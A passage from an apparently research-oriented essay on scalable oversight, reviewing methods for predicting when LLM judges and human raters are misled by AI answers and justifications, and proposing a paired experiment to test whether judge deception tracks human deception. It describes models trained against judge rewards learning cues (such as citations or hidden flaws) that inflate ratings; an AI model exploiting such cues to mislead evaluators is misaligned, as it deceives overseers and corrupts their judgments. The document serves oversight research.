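The method also works for quantities other than verdicts. An investigator could replace acceptance with the number of bits each receiver lost after reading the justification, to estimate people's average loss. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) takes a similar approach. It uses human ratings as the target and judge ratings as cheap supporting data, and calculates in advance how many of each a study needs.

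### Predicting reactions to a particular answer

Averages don't show which answers mislead people. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, predict the human rating of each answer from the judge's full probabilities. They assume that people and the judge respond to the same hidden score, and that the judge also responds to features such as length or formatting. For yes-or-no verdicts, the model is

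$$Z_{\text{people}} = \frac{Z_{\text{judge}} - \gamma X}{\beta} \qquad\qquad P(\text{people accept}) = \sigma(Z_{\text{people}} - \alpha)$$

$Z_{\text{judge}}$ is the log odds of the judge's probability, *X* is the feature, and γ is the feature's extra effect on the judge. β adjusts for how extreme the judge's probabilities are, and α adjusts for how strict people are. The values of α, β and γ come from a sample of human ratings.

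Suppose β is 2, α is 0, and a citation adds 1 to the judge's log odds without affecting people. The judge gives a wrong answer a 0.9 probability of being correct, which is a log odds of 2.2. The model predicts that 75% of people would accept the answer if it has no citation and 65% if it has one. The second figure is lower because part of the judge's confidence came from the citation.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested six judges on two benchmarks and found that the adjusted ratings agreed better with people's and were better calibrated. Their method also tests statistically whether a feature affects judges differently than people, which would help identify cues that mislead only judges. To predict the effect of a justification, an investigator would fit the model to human ratings of answers with and without justifications and compare its two predictions for each answer. Each prediction is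 still the share of people who accept the answer, not one person's credence. The researchers also describe a version for continuous ratings, which could be fitted to stated credences. As with the error rates, training may introduce a feature that the model leaves out.

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) combines the verdicts of many judges into one probability, using a small set of labeled examples. The method gives reliable judges more weight and reverses the votes of judges that are usually wrong, so a judge that is right 30% of the time is as useful as one that is right 70% of the time. It then fits a curve that adjusts the combined probability to match the labels. On four benchmarks, using every judge usually gave a better log score than using only the few most accurate ones, and the curve needed about 30 labels to work well.

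The principle is sound, because extra information can't hurt a forecaster who knows how reliable each source is. But the reported scores are hard to accept at face value. On one benchmark, the full panel picked the right answer 74% of the time before the final adjustment, and afterwards its log score corresponded to a probability of about 98% for the right answer. Adjusting a single number would not normally improve a forecast that much. The data may have always coded the right answer the same way, which the adjustment curve could learn without the judges.

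For studying deception, the choice of labels matters more than the number of judges. Li's labels record which answer is better. A panel adjusted to such labels learns to give wrong answers a low probability, even the ones people believe. To predict people's mistakes, the panel has to be adjusted to people's verdicts.

### Modeling what people believe

All these methods start from a judge's reaction and adjust it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) instead describes what the human evaluator believes about each answer. Earlier work by Lang and colleagues represented a belief as a probability for every possible course of events, which is more detail than anyone has in mind. The new paper uses a short list of features, such as whether a program is valid and whether it has a security flaw. It distinguishes the features a program has from those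 the evaluator believes it has, and assumes the evaluator's rating is the sum of the values of the believed features.

In one of their examples, an evaluator rates four programs and misses the only security flaw. We then can't infer from the ratings how much the evaluator dislikes flaws, because a reward function that rewards flaws fits the ratings as well as the correct one. Adding a program whose flaw the evaluator notices solves the problem. Suppose the evaluator gives −3 to that program, which is valid, and 2 to a valid program with a hidden flaw. Validity is then worth 2 and a flaw −5. The second program is worth −3 by the evaluator's own standards, so the hidden flaw led the evaluator to overrate it by 5 points.

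This calculation requires knowing that the evaluator missed the flaw. Lang and Forré show that an approximate model of the evaluator's beliefs is enough if a suitable linear translation turns its features and beliefs into the evaluator's. They suggest building this approximate model from the internal features of a large AI model, but their paper is theoretical and reports no test with human evaluators. An AI model that notices a flaw would also have to represent that a person wouldn't notice it. Results from Rahman and colleagues suggest that this is difficult. They prompted GPT-4o with participants' profiles to imitate them, but it remained more accurate after debate than the participants.

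### A paired experiment

None of these methods can show whether a judge's lost bits predict people's lost bits without data on both. An experiment could collect this data by training perhaps forty versions of one language model with different rewards. Some rewards would come from LLM judges, some from reward models with or without the source documents, and some from correctness alone. Every version would answer the same questions and justify its answers. The questions should have known answers that a rater can partly check in the time available, such as questions about a long story.

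The measurements on people would follow the earlier procedure for judges and use the same material. People would give a probability for the bare answer and another after reading the justification. As a control, different people would read neutral text instead of the justification.

Some people should see only the full response, because stating a first probability may influence the second. The judges should include the one that supplied the reward and at least one that didn't, because training may make only the former unreliable. The experiment should also include correct answers, to distinguish people who have become more lenient from people who have become worse at spotting errors.

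Wen and colleagues' payments rewarded overconfidence. Investigators can avoid this by paying 4 × (1 − (1 − *t*)²) dollars, where *t* is the probability the person gave to the truth. Someone who is 70% sure would earn $3.16 on average by saying 70% and $2.80 by saying 100%. Investigators can still report the results in bits, as long as they limit extreme readings.

To test whether the same answers mislead the judge and people, the investigator would correlate the judge's loss in bits with people's loss across wrong answers. Comparing different justifications for the same wrong answer would remove the effect of some questions being harder than others. Several people should rate each answer, so the investigator can measure how well one half of the raters predicts the other half. A judge can't reasonably be expected to predict people's ratings better than that. The investigator can use the same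 data to check Prentice's last condition, by testing whether people lose more bits to a trained model's answers than to the original model's when the judge's loss is the same.

In the test across training runs, the judge and people should rate different sets of answers. If both rated the same answers, an unusually convincing batch would raise both averages and make the judge look like a better predictor than it is. For the same reason, the human averages should not be adjusted using the judge's ratings, so this test should not use prediction-powered inference.

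The number of runs matters most. An observed correlation of 0.6 is compatible with a true value from about zero to 0.9 with ten runs, and from 0.35 to 0.77 with forty. Detecting a 10-point change in acceptance after a single run requires ratings of about 400 wrong answers from each version, or 16,400 ratings for forty versions and the original. At $1 to $10 a rating, that would cost between $16,000 and $164,000, not including repeated ratings, ratings of right answers, or controls.

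A judge that passed would still need checking. Schultzberg points out that if a company stops running user tests on the changes its judge approves, it no longer collects the data that would show the judge had stopped working. Schultzberg suggests continuing to test a random share of the approved changes on users. Researchers measuring misleading answers would likewise keep asking people for their credences on a random sample of every new model's answers.
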